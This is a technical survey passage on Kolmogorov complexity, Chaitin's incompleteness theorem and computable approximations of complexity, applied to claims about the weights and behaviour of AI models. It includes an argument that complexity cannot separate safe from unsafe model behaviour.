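Nearly all the statements that T fails to prove are true. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) points out that only finitely many strings have a K of at most L, so the statement holds for all the others. T can even prove, by counting programs, that strings with a K above L exist and make up almost all strings of a given length, but it cannot give an example.

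Bienvenu and colleagues sketch a second proof. To prove that K(x) is greater than L, one has to rule out every program of up to L bits as a source of x. If a program halts, one can run it and check the output. The obstacle is programs that run forever, because one needs some other way to prove that they never print x. For Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, one can construct a program p of k bits such that, for every string x, the assumption that p prints x is consistent with the axioms. The axioms therefore cannot prove that any string has plain complexity greater than k.

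Some papers on AI verification apply Chaitin's theorem to the behaviour of AI systems. Applying it this way requires further premises about what a certificate has to prove.

### What the threshold measures

Chaitin interpreted the number L in terms of a theory's information content, which *Leibniz, Information, Math and Physics* defines as the size of the smallest program that generates all the theory's theorems. If this size is N bits, the theory cannot prove that any particular object has complexity greater than N + c, where c does not depend on the theory. He once compared this to having "ten pounds of axioms and a twenty-pound theorem", where the theorem cannot be derived from the axioms.

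The constant c depends on the programming language and on the details of the set-up. In *The Limits of Mathematics*, a summary of a course he gave in 1994, Chaitin reports c as 2,359 bits for one version of the course notes, 1,127 for an alternative version, 994 for the third and 735 for the fourth.

Raatikainen (1998), in *On Interpreting Chaitin’s Incompleteness Theorem*, accepts the theorem and rejects the interpretation. His first argument is that one can move the threshold at will by changing the code in which one writes programs. He measures complexity by a program's position in a numbered list, but similar constructions work with lengths in bits. Let U be an ordinary reference machine, and choose any sound theory T, such as set theory. Define a machine V as follows:

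- on the program 0, V searches the proofs of T for a theorem of the form "the complexity of x on V is greater than 1" and prints that x;
- on a program that consists of 1 followed by y, V does what U does with y.

A standard theorem of computability theory allows the definition of V to refer to V itself. If T proved that some string has a complexity of more than 1 bit on V, the one-bit program 0 would print that string, and the theorem would be false. So T cannot prove this of any string, however strong a theory we choose for T. Neither can any weaker theory, so all of them have practically the same threshold on V.

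Choosing a different machine can make the threshold arbitrarily large. Suppose that the program 0 prints the axioms of T and that every other program must begin with b ones to have any effect. The axioms then have a complexity of 1 bit, and T can easily prove that every other string has a complexity of at least b. Chaitin's inequality still holds on this machine, but only because the constant c is now about as large as b.

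Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff call these arguments sound but disagree with the conclusion, for three reasons. The first is that the examples rely on unnatural machines, and one can require the stricter kind of universality, simulation by a fixed prefix. This doesn't help against the two machines above, which meet the requirement whenever U does. The second is that a mathematical model need not behave well in pathological cases. The third is that the same objection would apply to Kolmogorov's remark about *War and Peace*, since some optimal machine gives that text a complexity of zero. The third reply is stronger, but it limits Chaitin's reading to machines that people accept as reasonable.

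Their third reason is a 2005 theorem by Calude and Jürgensen. For a class of statements similar to Chaitin's, the probability that a statement of length n is provable tends to zero as n grows, while the probability that it is true stays above a fixed positive number. Unprovable truths are therefore common, but the theorem doesn't connect the threshold with the content of the axioms.

Raatikainen also gives arguments that don't depend on strange machines. Adding complicated definitions to a theory makes its axioms longer but lets it prove no new facts in the original language, so its threshold stays the same. Robinson arithmetic is so weak that it proves hardly any interesting mathematics, but adding the right finite list of true statements that certain programs never halt gives it the same threshold as second-order arithmetic, which is strong enough for practically all ordinary mathematics.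 One more such statement can raise the threshold further, though the two theories still differ greatly in strength. Michiel van Lambalgen had argued in 1989 that infinitely many theories of increasing strength share a single threshold, and that nobody knew whether set theory has a higher threshold than Peano arithmetic.

According to Raatikainen, the mistake is to confuse a sufficient limit with the smallest one. Chaitin's proof gives a number that the theory cannot prove any particular string's complexity exceeds. It does not give the smallest such number, and no general method can, because using one repeatedly would solve the halting problem. In a 2001 message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, Raatikainen corrected a small point in his paper but maintained that many quite different codings have an equal claim to be the standard one. Calude (2002), in *Chaitin Ω numbers,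 Solovay machines, and Gödel incompleteness*, discusses an extreme case of dependence on the choice of coding. Robert Solovay built a universal machine for which set theory, if it proves only truths about arithmetic, cannot determine a single binary digit of the probability that a random program halts.

Chaitin's reading works rather well for one family of theories. Bienvenu and colleagues take the first n-bit string whose plain complexity is at least n and add this fact to Peano arithmetic as an axiom. Every earlier n-bit string has a program shorter than n bits, so the search from above can be run within the theory until it has found one for each. By the reasoning given earlier for the complexity table, this takes long enough to settle whether each program of up to about n bits halts. The extended theory therefore proves all true lower bounds on complexity up to n minus a constant and none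 above n plus a constant.

*Revisiting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem* (Porter, 2021) examines whether such results could vindicate Chaitin's claims. But the axiom's strength comes from the choice of string. Bienvenu and colleagues also prove that, for any statement arithmetic cannot prove, adding such axioms for most strings of every length can still leave it unprovable. *On Chaitin's Heuristic Principle and Halting Probability* (2023), which tries to rescue the idea that a theorem can be too heavy for its axioms, acknowledges that nobody has found a satisfactory measure of weight.

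The dispute does not affect the theorem. On any optimal machine, every sound theory has a finite threshold L, and the length of a program that lists the theory's theorems, plus a constant for that machine, is an upper bound on L. An argument that uses L only as a limit on what the theory can prove does not depend on Chaitin's interpretation of the theorem. But the critics' examples refute the further claim that a theory with more complex axioms can prove correspondingly higher complexity values.

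### Upper bounds, lower bounds and comparisons

A safety argument that appeals to K may need an upper bound, a lower bound or both. A short program that prints a string is enough to show that the string is simple. Anyone can check this by running the program, and it doesn't matter how the program was found. Showing that a string is complex requires a proof that no short program prints it, which no theory can provide above its threshold. Showing that x is simpler than y generally requires an upper bound for x and a lower bound for y.

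One can often prove that x is not much more complex than y without knowing K(x) or K(y). If a short program turns y into x, then K(x) is at most K(y) plus the length of that program, up to a constant. For example, a chapter cannot be much more complex than the book it comes from, since a short program can extract it. But this does not show that the chapter is simpler than the book.

| Claim | What it needs | What one can establish |
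|---|---|---|
| x is simple | An upper bound on K(x) | A program that prints x is enough |
| x is complex | A lower bound on K(x) | No proof above the threshold L for a named x |
| K(x) is exactly n | Both bounds | No proof if n is greater than L + 1 |
| x is simpler than y | Generally an upper bound on K(x) and a lower bound on K(y) | Provable this way only if the lower bound on K(y) stays within the threshold |
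| x is at most slightly more complex than y | A short program that turns y into x | Provable even if both values are unknown |
| Most strings of n bits are complex | A count of the short programs | Provable, but without naming an example |
| A string from fair coin flips is complex | The same count, and a fair coin | True with high probability, but with no proof for the particular string above L |

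The last two claims in the table are exceptions to the rule that high lower bounds cannot be established. Counting gives a high lower bound for all but a small fraction of the strings of each length, and also for a string from a random process. If someone tosses a fair coin n times, the probability that the result has a plain complexity below n − 1,000 is less than 2^(−1000). For a large n, the lower bound for this specific string cannot be proved, but it is as certain as anything in the natural sciences.

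This certainty depends on knowing that coin flips produced the string. A standard random number generator can turn a 256-bit seed into a million bits that pass the usual statistical tests. The complexity of this output is at most the combined length of the seed, the generator's code and a description of the number one million, perhaps a few thousand bits in total. Someone who receives only the million bits and finds no pattern in them therefore cannot conclude that their complexity is high.

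Bienvenu and colleagues asked whether one could strengthen arithmetic by tossing coins to generate strings and adding lower bounds on the strings' complexity as new axioms. The total probability of adding a false axiom is at most ε, which can be made as small as one likes, and the new theory proves statements that arithmetic cannot. But if the procedure has a probability greater than ε of proving a statement fixed in advance, arithmetic could already prove that statement. The random axioms therefore don't help to prove any particular theorem that was previously out of reach, though they can make some proofs much shorter if a standard conjecture about computational complexity holds.

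## What the measure counts when the object is an AI model

A claim that an AI model has high Kolmogorov complexity can be about its weights, its behaviour, or a transcript. The weights are the numbers that a neural network learns in training, stored in a file, which is a finite string. The behaviour is the function from inputs to outputs that the model computes with those weights. A transcript is a string that records one input and the model's reply. Each has its own K, and the three values can differ greatly.

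*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) defines an AI system as a function, regardless of how it is implemented, so K in its theorems is the Kolmogorov complexity of the system's behaviour. Language models usually generate text by sampling at random from a probability distribution, so the same input can produce different replies. The definition still works if the random seed is treated as part of the input or the distribution itself as the output.

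### How the three values limit one another

Prefix programs need no separators, so one program can contain several others in a row. The K of anything assembled from parts is therefore at most the sum of the parts' K values, plus a constant c for the instructions that combine them. Write w for the weights, f for the behaviour, and (a, b) for a transcript with input a and reply b. Then

K(f) ≤ K(w) + K(code that runs the network) + c,

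because a program can first produce the weights and then run the network on any input it receives. If the model is deterministic, then also

K(a, b) ≤ K(f) + K(a) + c,

because a program can produce the input and apply f to it.

Neither inequality holds in reverse. Suppose that the last layer of a network multiplies everything by zero. The network gives the same output for every input, so K(f) is tiny, but the weights in the other layers can be random bits, which makes K(w) about as large as the file. The weights of ordinary networks also contain surplus information, though less of it. Two units in the same hidden layer can swap places, together with their connections, and the network still computes the same function apart from rounding. Specifying one order for a layer of 1,000 units takes about 8,500 bits, and the file may contain all of them even though they don't affect the network's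 behaviour.

A transcript can also be far more complex than the behaviour behind it. A program that repeats its input has a K of a few bits, but a transcript in which it repeats a million coin flips has a K of about a million bits. Random sampling has a similar effect. If a model picks each of 1,000 words from two equally likely options, specifying the reply takes about 1,000 bits even given the model and the input, and all of those bits come from the random numbers. A transcript can also be far simpler than the model that produced it, as when a very complex model answers "yes".

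### Two upper bounds on the weights

The size of the weights file gives the simplest upper bound on a model's Kolmogorov complexity. A model with 70 billion parameters at 16 bits each has a weights file of 1.12 trillion bits, or 140 gigabytes. K(w), the complexity of the weights, is at most that size plus a constant and about 50 bits to state the file's length. K(f), the complexity of the function the network computes, is at most the same total plus the length of the code that runs the network.

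Rao gives a general formula in which a network's complexity grows with the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, plus the length of a description of the architecture. Rao presents the formula as an approximation of K, but it gives only an upper bound because it is based on one way of writing the network down.

The true value could be far lower. Almost all files of 1.12 trillion bits are incompressible, but this is little evidence about a trained network, because training does not pick a file uniformly at random. Nor can we prove that the complexity is high, because Chaitin's theorem rules out proofs that it exceeds a threshold L. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) notes that L is often no more than a few thousand bits on typical machines.

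The second bound comes from the way the weights arose. If training is deterministic, the same code, data and random seed always lead to the same weights, so

K(w) ≤ K(training code) + K(data) + K(seed) + c.

Training on parallel hardware is often not exactly reproducible, because the order in which processors add numbers can vary from run to run, and the rounding errors vary with it. A program that reproduces one particular run must also contain a record of those variations.

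For a large language model, the training data can be so large that the second bound is useless. Ten trillion words or word fragments at 16 bits each come to 160 trillion bits before compression, more than a hundred times the size of the weights file in the example. The second bound is better when there is little data or the data compress well. Finzi and colleagues point out that the size of the stored weights can greatly overestimate the information in them, especially for a large model that has learned from little data. *Requential Coding* (2026) describes an encoding of the training process whose length does not depend on the number of parameters or the entropy of the data.

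### A network that learned from its own games

The gap between the two bounds is widest when a model generates its own training data. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, learned this way. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes how the program started with random parameters and no knowledge of a game except its rules. It then played against itself, and training adjusted its neural network to predict who would win and which moves a search through possible continuations would favour. After 700,000 training steps, AlphaZero played 100 games of chess against Stockfish, a champion chess program, and lost none. During training, it also discovered the most common human openings.

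No outside data enter the bound in this case:

K(w) ≤ K(rules) + K(training code) + K(seed) + c.

Finzi and colleagues describe the result as a small deterministic program producing megabytes of information in the weights (a megabyte is eight million bits). If the rules and the code fit into 100 kilobytes, for example, K(w) is at most about 800,000 bits plus the length of the seed. Making the network ten times larger requires changing a few numbers in the code, which adds only a few bits to the bound, so a large weights file is not evidence of high complexity.

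The short description behind this bound covers a rerun in which the code fixes the order of events. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 processors to generate games and another 64 to train the network. With so many machines working in parallel, small differences in timing can affect which games the network sees and when. To specify the weights of the original run, the description might also need a long record of the timing.

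The conclusion that AlphaZero learned almost nothing seems absurd, and Finzi and colleagues attribute this to an assumption of unlimited computing power. Someone who could run any program instantly would find the training code as useful as the trained network, but anyone else would need thousands of hours of computation to get the network from the code.

A short program can play perfect chess by following every possible continuation to the end of the game and choosing the move with the best guaranteed result. No computer could finish the search, but running time does not count toward K. The program needs the rules of chess but no training code, so the upper bound on K is lower for perfect play than for AlphaZero's imperfect play.

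### Entropy, logical depth and sophistication

A behaviour, like a string of coin flips, can have high complexity and no structure. One example is a lookup table that gives a yes or no for each possible 40-bit question, with each answer decided by a coin flip. The table has 2^40 entries, so its K is almost certainly about 1.1 trillion bits, which is about the same as the upper bound for the model with 70 billion parameters.

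The opposite case is a short program that runs for a very long time. Suppose a program starts with a million bits, all 0 except for a single 1, applies a fixed scrambling rule 2^100 times, and prints the result. At a billion billion steps per second, this would take about 40,000 years. If the rule has no shortcut, nobody could predict the output, but the output's K is at most the program's length, perhaps a few thousand bits.

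Three other measures describe parts of what people expect from K in such cases.

**Shannon entropy** is the average number of bits needed to transmit the output of a random source. It equals the sum of p log(1/p) over the probabilities p of all possible outputs. A model that answers every question with a fair coin flip has an entropy of one bit per answer and a very low K. The lookup table has an enormous K, but it gives each question only one answer, so the entropy of the answer given the question is zero.

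**Logical depth**, which the physicist Charles Bennett introduced, measures computing time. *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues, 2013) uses a simple version, which considers only programs at most c bits longer than the shortest program for x. The depth of x is the time the fastest of these takes to produce x. *Correspondence and Independence of Numerical Evaluations of Algorithmic Information Measures* (2012) relates K to the length of a compressed file and depth to the time needed to decompress it. A string of ones and a string of coin flips are both shallow, because each has a near-shortest program that prints it quickly. The scrambled string is deep if there is no shortcut for computing it. A program that stores all million bits would print them quickly, but it is far too long to qualify.

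Depth fits the intuition about AlphaZero better than K does. If no short program produces the same weights much faster than training, the weights are deep. *What increases when a self organizing system organizes itself* (2012) summarises the "slow growth law" for depth, under which a fast deterministic process cannot turn shallow objects into deep ones. So if a network quickly gives a deep reply to a shallow question, the depth must come from the network.

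**Sophistication** measures the part of a description that captures regularities. A near-shortest description of x can consist of a program that halts on every input and the data from which that program produces x. The sophistication of x is the length of the shortest program in any such description. For a sequence of coin flips, the program only has to copy its data, so the sophistication is low and almost all of the description is data.

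An example from Antunes and colleagues shows how much K leaves out. The string that records whether each program shorter than n bits halts has 2^n − 1 bits, but its complexity is only about n. Someone who knows how many of the programs halt, a number of about n bits, can run them all in parallel until that many have stopped, and the rest will run forever. A string of n coin flips has about the same complexity but no structure.

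Depth and sophistication are defined differently, but Antunes and colleagues prove that they agree up to logarithmic terms if depth is converted from running time into the length of the shortest program that runs at least as long. Bédard (2020), in *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication*, shows that this agreement can fail when both are measured relative to additional information, because that information may help to solve the halting problem.

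| Object | K | Logical depth in running time | Sophistication |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million zeros | About 30 bits plus a constant, at most | Low | Low |
| Random answers to all 40-bit questions | Almost certainly about 1.1 trillion bits | Low for its length | Low |
| A million bits after 2^100 scrambling steps | At most a few thousand bits | High if there is no shortcut | At most about K |
| Weights from deterministic self-play | At most the rules, code and seed, plus a constant | High if training has no shortcut | At most about K |

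Sophistication does not solve the puzzle about AlphaZero, because it cannot exceed K by more than a constant. It is also unstable. Antunes and colleagues report that for some strings, allowing a slightly longer description lowers the sophistication from nearly the length of the string to almost nothing. High sophistication implies high K, so Chaitin's theorem also prevents anyone from proving that a particular string has high sophistication.

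Finzi and colleagues therefore propose a measure with a time limit, which they call epiplexity. It applies to descriptions of data that have two parts, a model that runs within the limit and the data encoded using that model. Epiplexity is the length of the model in the shortest such description. They tested it on cellular automata, rows of cells that are each 0 or 1 and change depending on their own state and their two neighbours'. Only 256 such rules exist, so eight bits are enough to name one. The researchers trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps from its random starting state. The models quickly mastered rule 15, made no progress on rule 30, and kept improving on rule 54 with more computing power. Given the starting rows, the Kolmogorov complexity of the correct answers is at most eight bits plus a constant for all three rules, yet only rule 54 had much structure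 for the models to learn.

### Why K does not measure danger

None of these quantities is a measure of harm, and for K one can prove that safe and unsafe behaviours may have nearly the same value. Suppose that a model with behaviour f gives a safe reply to every input. Let g be a behaviour that matches f everywhere except on one input a, where f gives the safe reply b and g gives a harmful reply b′. A program for g can consist of three parts:

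1. the shortest program for f, which has K(f) bits;
2. a description of a and b′, which takes K(a, b′) bits;
3. fixed instructions to return b′ if the input is a, and otherwise to run the program for f.

Hence

K(g) ≤ K(f) + K(a, b′) + c.

Exchanging the roles of f and g gives

K(f) ≤ K(g) + K(a, b) + c.

Changing the model's reply to one input can therefore raise K by at most the number of bits needed to specify the input and the new reply, plus a constant. It can lower K by at most the number of bits needed to specify the input and the old reply, plus a constant. If the input has 200 bits and each reply has 100, both limits are about 330 bits plus the constant. 330 bits is about three ten-billionths of an upper bound of 1.12 trillion bits.

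These inequalities apply to the behaviours f and g. Two weights files that compute f and g may differ in complexity by much more, since a file can contain any amount of information that does not affect the outputs.

Two systems can give opposite outputs and still have almost the same K. Suppose one system answers yes or no when asked whether an action is permissible, and a second always gives the opposite answer. Adding a short instruction to reverse the output turns a program for either system into a program for the other, so their complexities differ by at most a constant.

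It follows that no limit on K can separate safe behaviours from unsafe ones. Suppose a regulator could compute K and approved every system below a threshold. If a safe behaviour fell below the threshold by more than 330 bits plus the constant, its unsafe variant would pass as well. Being able to compute K would not prevent this, because K is the wrong quantity to measure. A gap of 330 bits may also disappear under a different reference machine.

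Large differences in K are no better as a guide to how dangerous a system is. A controller that opens a valve regardless of its sensor readings has a K of a few bits but could cause a disaster, while a quiz program that stores a trillion random answers has an enormous K and may be harmless.

Among the models that training actually produces, the dangerous ones may still tend to be more complex. The derivation does not rule this out, because it covers all possible behaviours and does not account for how often training leads to each. Such a pattern would be an empirical finding about training. Applying it to a particular model would also require an estimate of that model's complexity, and the size of a 140-gigabyte file gives only an upper bound on K of about 1.12 trillion bits.

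## Computable substitutes and how they fail

The size of a weights file is a computable substitute for K, but it can be far larger than K. Researchers who want a better estimate use file compressors, trained predictors, surveys of very small Turing machines, and versions of K with a time limit.

### File compressors and Lempel-Ziv complexity

Most file compressors exploit repetition. The methods of Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv read a file from left to right and replace any passage that has already occurred with a pointer to the earlier copy. The widely used program gzip does this and then gives frequent symbols shorter codes. Lempel-Ziv complexity is a score based on the same procedure. It grows with the number of new passages, so a string with many repeats scores low.

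A compressed file and its decompression program together reproduce the original, so K is at most their combined length plus a constant. This bound can be very loose. *Complexity, Entropy and the Physics of gzip*, a web page from 2003, gives an example with a pseudorandom number generator, a program that computes a random-looking sequence from a fixed starting value, the seed. The program and its seed take up 15,574 bytes, and specifying how many characters to print adds at most four. For 100 million zeros and ones, the gzip-compressed file and the decompressor took up 15,949,691 bytes, about a thousand times as much. Packing eight characters into each byte would have taken only 12.5 million bytes. Part of the excess comes from gzip's limit on the length of the passages it can match, but a version without this limit would probably still give a figure about 800 times too high.

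Vitányi considers compressors a reasonable way to approximate K for natural data. He assumes that such data contain no complicated mathematical constructions like the digits of pi, and that a good compressor finds the data's main regularities, so the compressed length is not much greater than K. He cites a formal version by Bloem and colleagues, in which the source belongs to a known class of models and the probability of an error of more than k bits falls exponentially with k. But that work does not supply concrete classes for real data, and running a compressor cannot confirm the assumption.

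Trained weights are a doubtful case. If training is deterministic, the weights AlphaZero learned from its own games have a short description, but gzip cannot find it, because decompressing it would mean rerunning the training.

Compressors also need long inputs to work well. In *The KoLMogorov Test*, Yoran, Zheng and colleagues (2025) applied gzip to audio recordings cut into pieces of different lengths. Gzip reduced 16-byte pieces to 97 per cent of their size, 128-byte pieces to 62 per cent, and one-megabyte pieces to 40 per cent.

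### Minimum description length and prequential coding

Any program that predicts the next symbol can serve as a compressor. *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (2026) describes arithmetic coding, which represents a whole sequence as a single number. It uses about −log₂ p bits for a symbol to which the predictor gave probability p. A symbol with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one with probability 1/1,000 takes about ten. Language models assign a probability to each token of a text, so adding up the bits gives a code length for the text.

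Yoran and colleagues compare three ways to compress a 592-bit sequence of 74 numbers, which contains several runs rising in equal steps. gzip needs more than 592 bits, a language model needs 416, and a short program needs 320. These figures don't count the language model's weights or the program's interpreter.

*Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses language-model code lengths as upper bounds on Kolmogorov complexity, for a reference machine that already contains the model and the coder. On an ordinary reference machine, the bound must also include the model's weights, which can exceed a trillion bits.

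The principle of minimum description length, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, counts both parts. It selects the model that minimises

L(model) + L(data given the model),

where L is the length under a stated code. Fortnow (2026), in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, connects this principle with the usual way of training neural networks. Once the number of weights is fixed, so is most of the first term, and training reduces the second. The total is an upper bound on K, up to a constant, but writing out every weight can make it very loose.

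Prequential coding avoids this cost by encoding each item with a model trained only on the earlier ones:

1. The sender and the receiver start with the same untrained model and the same training code.
2. The sender encodes the next item using the model's current predictions.
3. The receiver decodes the item, and both of them train their copies of the model on it.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until the data run out.

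The receiver ends up with the trained weights although nobody has sent them. If p_i is the probability that the model gives to item i after training on the items before it, then for n items

K(data) ≤ −(log p_1 + log p_2 + … + log p_n) + K(training code) + K(n) + c.

The sum is small if the model learns to predict well early on. The receiver must reproduce the training exactly, because small rounding differences can make the rest of the message unreadable.

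A simple predictor shows where the method fails. After each bit, it sets the probability of a 1 to (ones so far + 1)/(bits so far + 2). Suppose it encodes 1,000 bits in which every tenth bit is 0 and the rest are 1. The code length is about 474 bits, the same as for any other arrangement of 900 ones and 100 zeros, because the predictor ignores order. Yet a program that prints the pattern needs only about 17 bits for the number 1,000, plus a constant. A predictor that used the previous nine bits would soon learn this rule but would miss others. The code length therefore depends on the chosen predictor, and often on the order of the data.

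### Estimates from small Turing machines

Compressors do badly on very short strings, so Zenil and colleagues use the coding theorem instead. They run all Turing machines of a given small size and use the frequency of x among the outputs in place of its algorithmic probability. If a fraction q of the machines that halt produce x, the estimate of K(x) is −log q.

In one experiment, the machines had four states and two symbols and moved on a two-dimensional grid, so their outputs were small black-and-white patterns. The researchers first ran a large random sample to find a suitable time limit. The slowest halting machine in the sample took 1,483 steps. The full survey took 12 days on 25 processors. About 492 billion machines halted, producing 1,068,618 different patterns. The highest possible estimate from such a survey is about 39 bits, for a pattern that appears only once.

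To check the method, Zenil and colleagues grouped short strings by their estimated complexity, joined each group into a file and compressed the files. The files made from strings with higher estimates compressed less, which is evidence that the method and the compressor agree on which strings look regular. Both could miss the same regularities.

Vitányi objects that the method ignores the constant in the coding theorem. The proof uses a special machine to decode a complicated code, and the constant includes a description of that machine. He puts the constant at much more than 100 bits, while the values in the experiments he discusses are below about 20, so ignoring it could make the estimates unreliable. He asserts this figure without calculating it, and a large constant in a proof does not imply that the actual error is large. But the method's defenders need a guarantee that the error is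 small, which the theorem does not provide. Vitányi also points out that a formula in a related paper uses weights that add up to infinity, although probabilities cannot add up to more than 1.

Another option is to measure simplicity only within a fixed list of programs. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) uses 177,591 programs that generate sequences from a three-symbol alphabet. Some repeat a pattern of up to five symbols, and others compute each symbol from the previous one or two. The simplest program has about 117,000 times the weight of the most complex one, a difference of about 17 bits. A computer can find the shortest program for a sequence by checking every program on the list. However, a sequence that follows a rule outside the list gets no complexity value, however simple the rule.

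### Experiments on neural networks' preference for simple functions

Neural networks often have enough parameters to fit their training data in a vast number of ways, most of which would give wrong answers on new data. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) argues that networks generalise because they favour simple functions. The researchers studied functions that take seven yes-or-no inputs and return yes or no. There are 128 possible combinations of inputs, so a string of 128 bits records the whole function. They measured the string's complexity with a Lempel-Ziv-type score.

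They first gave a ten-layer network random weights 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. A function's probability roughly halved with each one-point increase in its complexity score. The number of functions roughly doubles with each point, so the network was about equally likely to produce a function of any given complexity, whereas a function picked at random from all 2^128 is almost certain to be complex.

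The researchers could also weaken the preference for simple functions by drawing the initial weights from a wider range. With the widest range, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average one, but there were so many complex functions that together they were more probable. The researchers then trained networks with the stronger and the weaker preference on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no mistakes, and tested them on the other 64, with 1,000 random starts for each. The networks with the stronger preference made far fewer errors on simple target functions, but both kinds did poorly on very complex ones. Picking at random among the 2^64 functions that fit the training data was no better than guessing.

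For images of handwritten digits and everyday objects, a wider range of initial weights also led to more errors on new images. No table could list a network's answer to every possible image, so the researchers switched to a measure that estimates how densely the boundaries between the network's answers are packed.

The researchers varied the strength of the preference for simple functions without changing the architecture or training method, so their results are good evidence that this preference helps small networks generalise. They are much weaker evidence about K. An interpreter for binary lambda calculus takes over 200 bits, more than the entire 128-bit table, so the invariance theorem cannot guarantee that one of these functions is simpler than another on every reasonable machine. Mingard and colleagues report similar results with other complexity measures, but those are also substitutes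 for K. They also think much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from other preferences, which the training procedure introduces. An argument that large models will acquire simple goals therefore needs further evidence.

### Language models as program finders

In the KoLMogorov Test, language models try to write the shortest program that prints a given sequence. Yoran and colleagues used recorded speech, human DNA, Wikipedia text, and synthetic sequences made by combining simple operations. The natural sequences were 128 bytes long, and the synthetic ones averaged 76 bytes. They also trained their own model, SeqCoder-8B, on a million synthetic sequences paired with their programs. The table gives the percentage of programs that printed the right sequence and, in brackets, the average size of the correct programs relative to the gzipped data. Values above 1 mean that gzip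 did better.

| Model | Speech, 8-bit | DNA | Text | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 15.0 (1.66) | 24.8 (2.06) | 6.5 (3.17) | 33.3 (2.18) |
| GPT-4o | 36.4 (1.43) | 50.3 (1.73) | 54.2 (1.94) | 44.7 (1.65) |
| SeqCoder-8B | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 92.5 (0.56) |

Most of the correct answers to the natural sequences were trivial. In a sample the researchers inspected by hand, more than 95 per cent just wrote out the data in some form. SeqCoder-8B found short programs for the kind of sequence it had trained on, but almost none for real data.

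The length of a correct program is an upper bound on K, but a wrong program gives no information about K, because the model may have missed a short program that works. The test also rejects any program that runs for more than five seconds, although running time does not count toward K.

All three models in the table are based on systems from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about current models. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, reports a similar result on a newer test, SuperARC. When asked for the pattern behind a sequence, language models mostly gave the equivalent of "print the sequence". He attributes this partly to the test's design. Most of its sequences are binary, which makes the models' general knowledge useless, and some allow more than one reasonable continuation.

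### Versions of K with a time limit

A time limit removes the problem of programs that never halt. The time-bounded complexity K^t(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x within t steps, where t is usually a fixed power of the length of x. A computer can compute K^t(x) by running every program up to about the length of x for t steps each.

K^t adds only a time limit to the definition of K, so it is never less than K. Lower bounds of the kind that Chaitin's theorem makes unprovable for K can be proved for K^t, by running every shorter program up to the time limit and checking that none prints x. But this takes far too long in practice. Proving that K^t(x) is greater than 300 would require running around 2^300 programs, unless there is a shortcut.

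Leonid Levin's version, Kt, has no fixed limit and adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program:

Kt(x) = the smallest value of |p| + log(running time of p), over all programs p that output x.

Kt adds the base-2 logarithm of a program's running time to its length in bits, and Kt(x) is the smallest such total among programs that output x. Doubling the running time therefore raises the total by as much as adding one bit to the program. A 100-bit program that takes 2^20 steps has a total of 120, which is higher than the 115 of a 110-bit program that takes 2^5 steps. Kt is computable because a program with x written into it gives an upper bound on Kt(x), and only finitely many combinations of length and running time fall below that bound.

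The formula for Kt comes from Levin's search method, which runs all programs in parallel and gives shorter ones more computing time. Hernández-Orallo explains that this search finds a program p after at most about 2^|p| times p's running time. The logarithm of that product is |p| plus the logarithm of the running time, so Kt measures how hard it is to find x by blind search.

Kt and K^t can differ widely. The string produced by 2^100 scrambling steps in the previous section has a program of perhaps a few thousand bits, and the program's running time adds only about 120 bits to Kt. But if t is the square of the string's length, that program is far too slow to count toward K^t. If there is no shortcut for the scrambling, K^t may be close to a million bits.

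Hernández-Orallo adapts Kt to language models by treating the model as the reference machine and a prompt as the program. The length of a prompt is its code length under the model's probabilities, and the running time is the number of tokens (word fragments) the model processes. The prompt "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy" is enough to continue a list that begins with Italy, Slovenia and Croatia, because the model already encodes the geography. Each test item must have only one reasonable answer. The letters a, b, b, c, c do not qualify, since one simple rule continues them with c and another with d.

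Twelve language models took this test, with a 14-billion-parameter model as the reference machine. The correlation between an item's estimated Kt and the models' performance was −0.79. Items with higher estimates were generally harder, so the estimate is useful for predicting difficulty. Items that the method could certify but the strongest model could not solve spanned about 190 bits. But the choice of reference machine is a convention, and another model may give different values. Finding the shortest prompt is also intractable in general, so the values are upper bounds.

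### One-way functions and pseudorandom strings

A one-way function is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is the standard candidate, since nobody knows a fast way to recover the primes from the product on an ordinary computer. Much of cryptography depends on such functions, but nobody has proved that they exist.

Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass showed in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020) that, for any fixed polynomial time bound t at least slightly larger than the string length n, one-way functions exist if and only if K^t is hard to compute exactly on a noticeable fraction of strings. Specifically, there must be a polynomial q such that every efficient program gives the wrong value of K^t for at least a fraction 1/q(n) of all n-bit strings. Estimating K^t is easier, since most strings are nearly incompressible and "about n"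 is almost right for almost all of them. Strings for which this estimate is badly wrong are rare among uniformly random strings, but a computer can produce them easily if one-way functions exist.

It does so with a cryptographic pseudorandom generator, which expands a short random seed into a long string that no efficient program can reliably tell from coin flips. Fortnow cites the proof by Håstad, Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby that any one-way function is enough to build one. Suppose that such a generator turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits. No efficient compressor can shorten its output by more than 20 bits, except for a negligible fraction of seeds:

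1. Suppose that a compressor could do this for one seed in a hundred.
2. By the counting argument, it can do so for fewer than one in a million strings of real coin flips.
3. Someone could therefore run the compressor on an unknown string and check whether the result is more than 20 bits shorter.
4. This would happen about 1 per cent of the time with the generator and less than 0.0001 per cent of the time with coin flips.
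5. The compressor would then be an efficient way to tell the two apart, which contradicts the definition of the generator.

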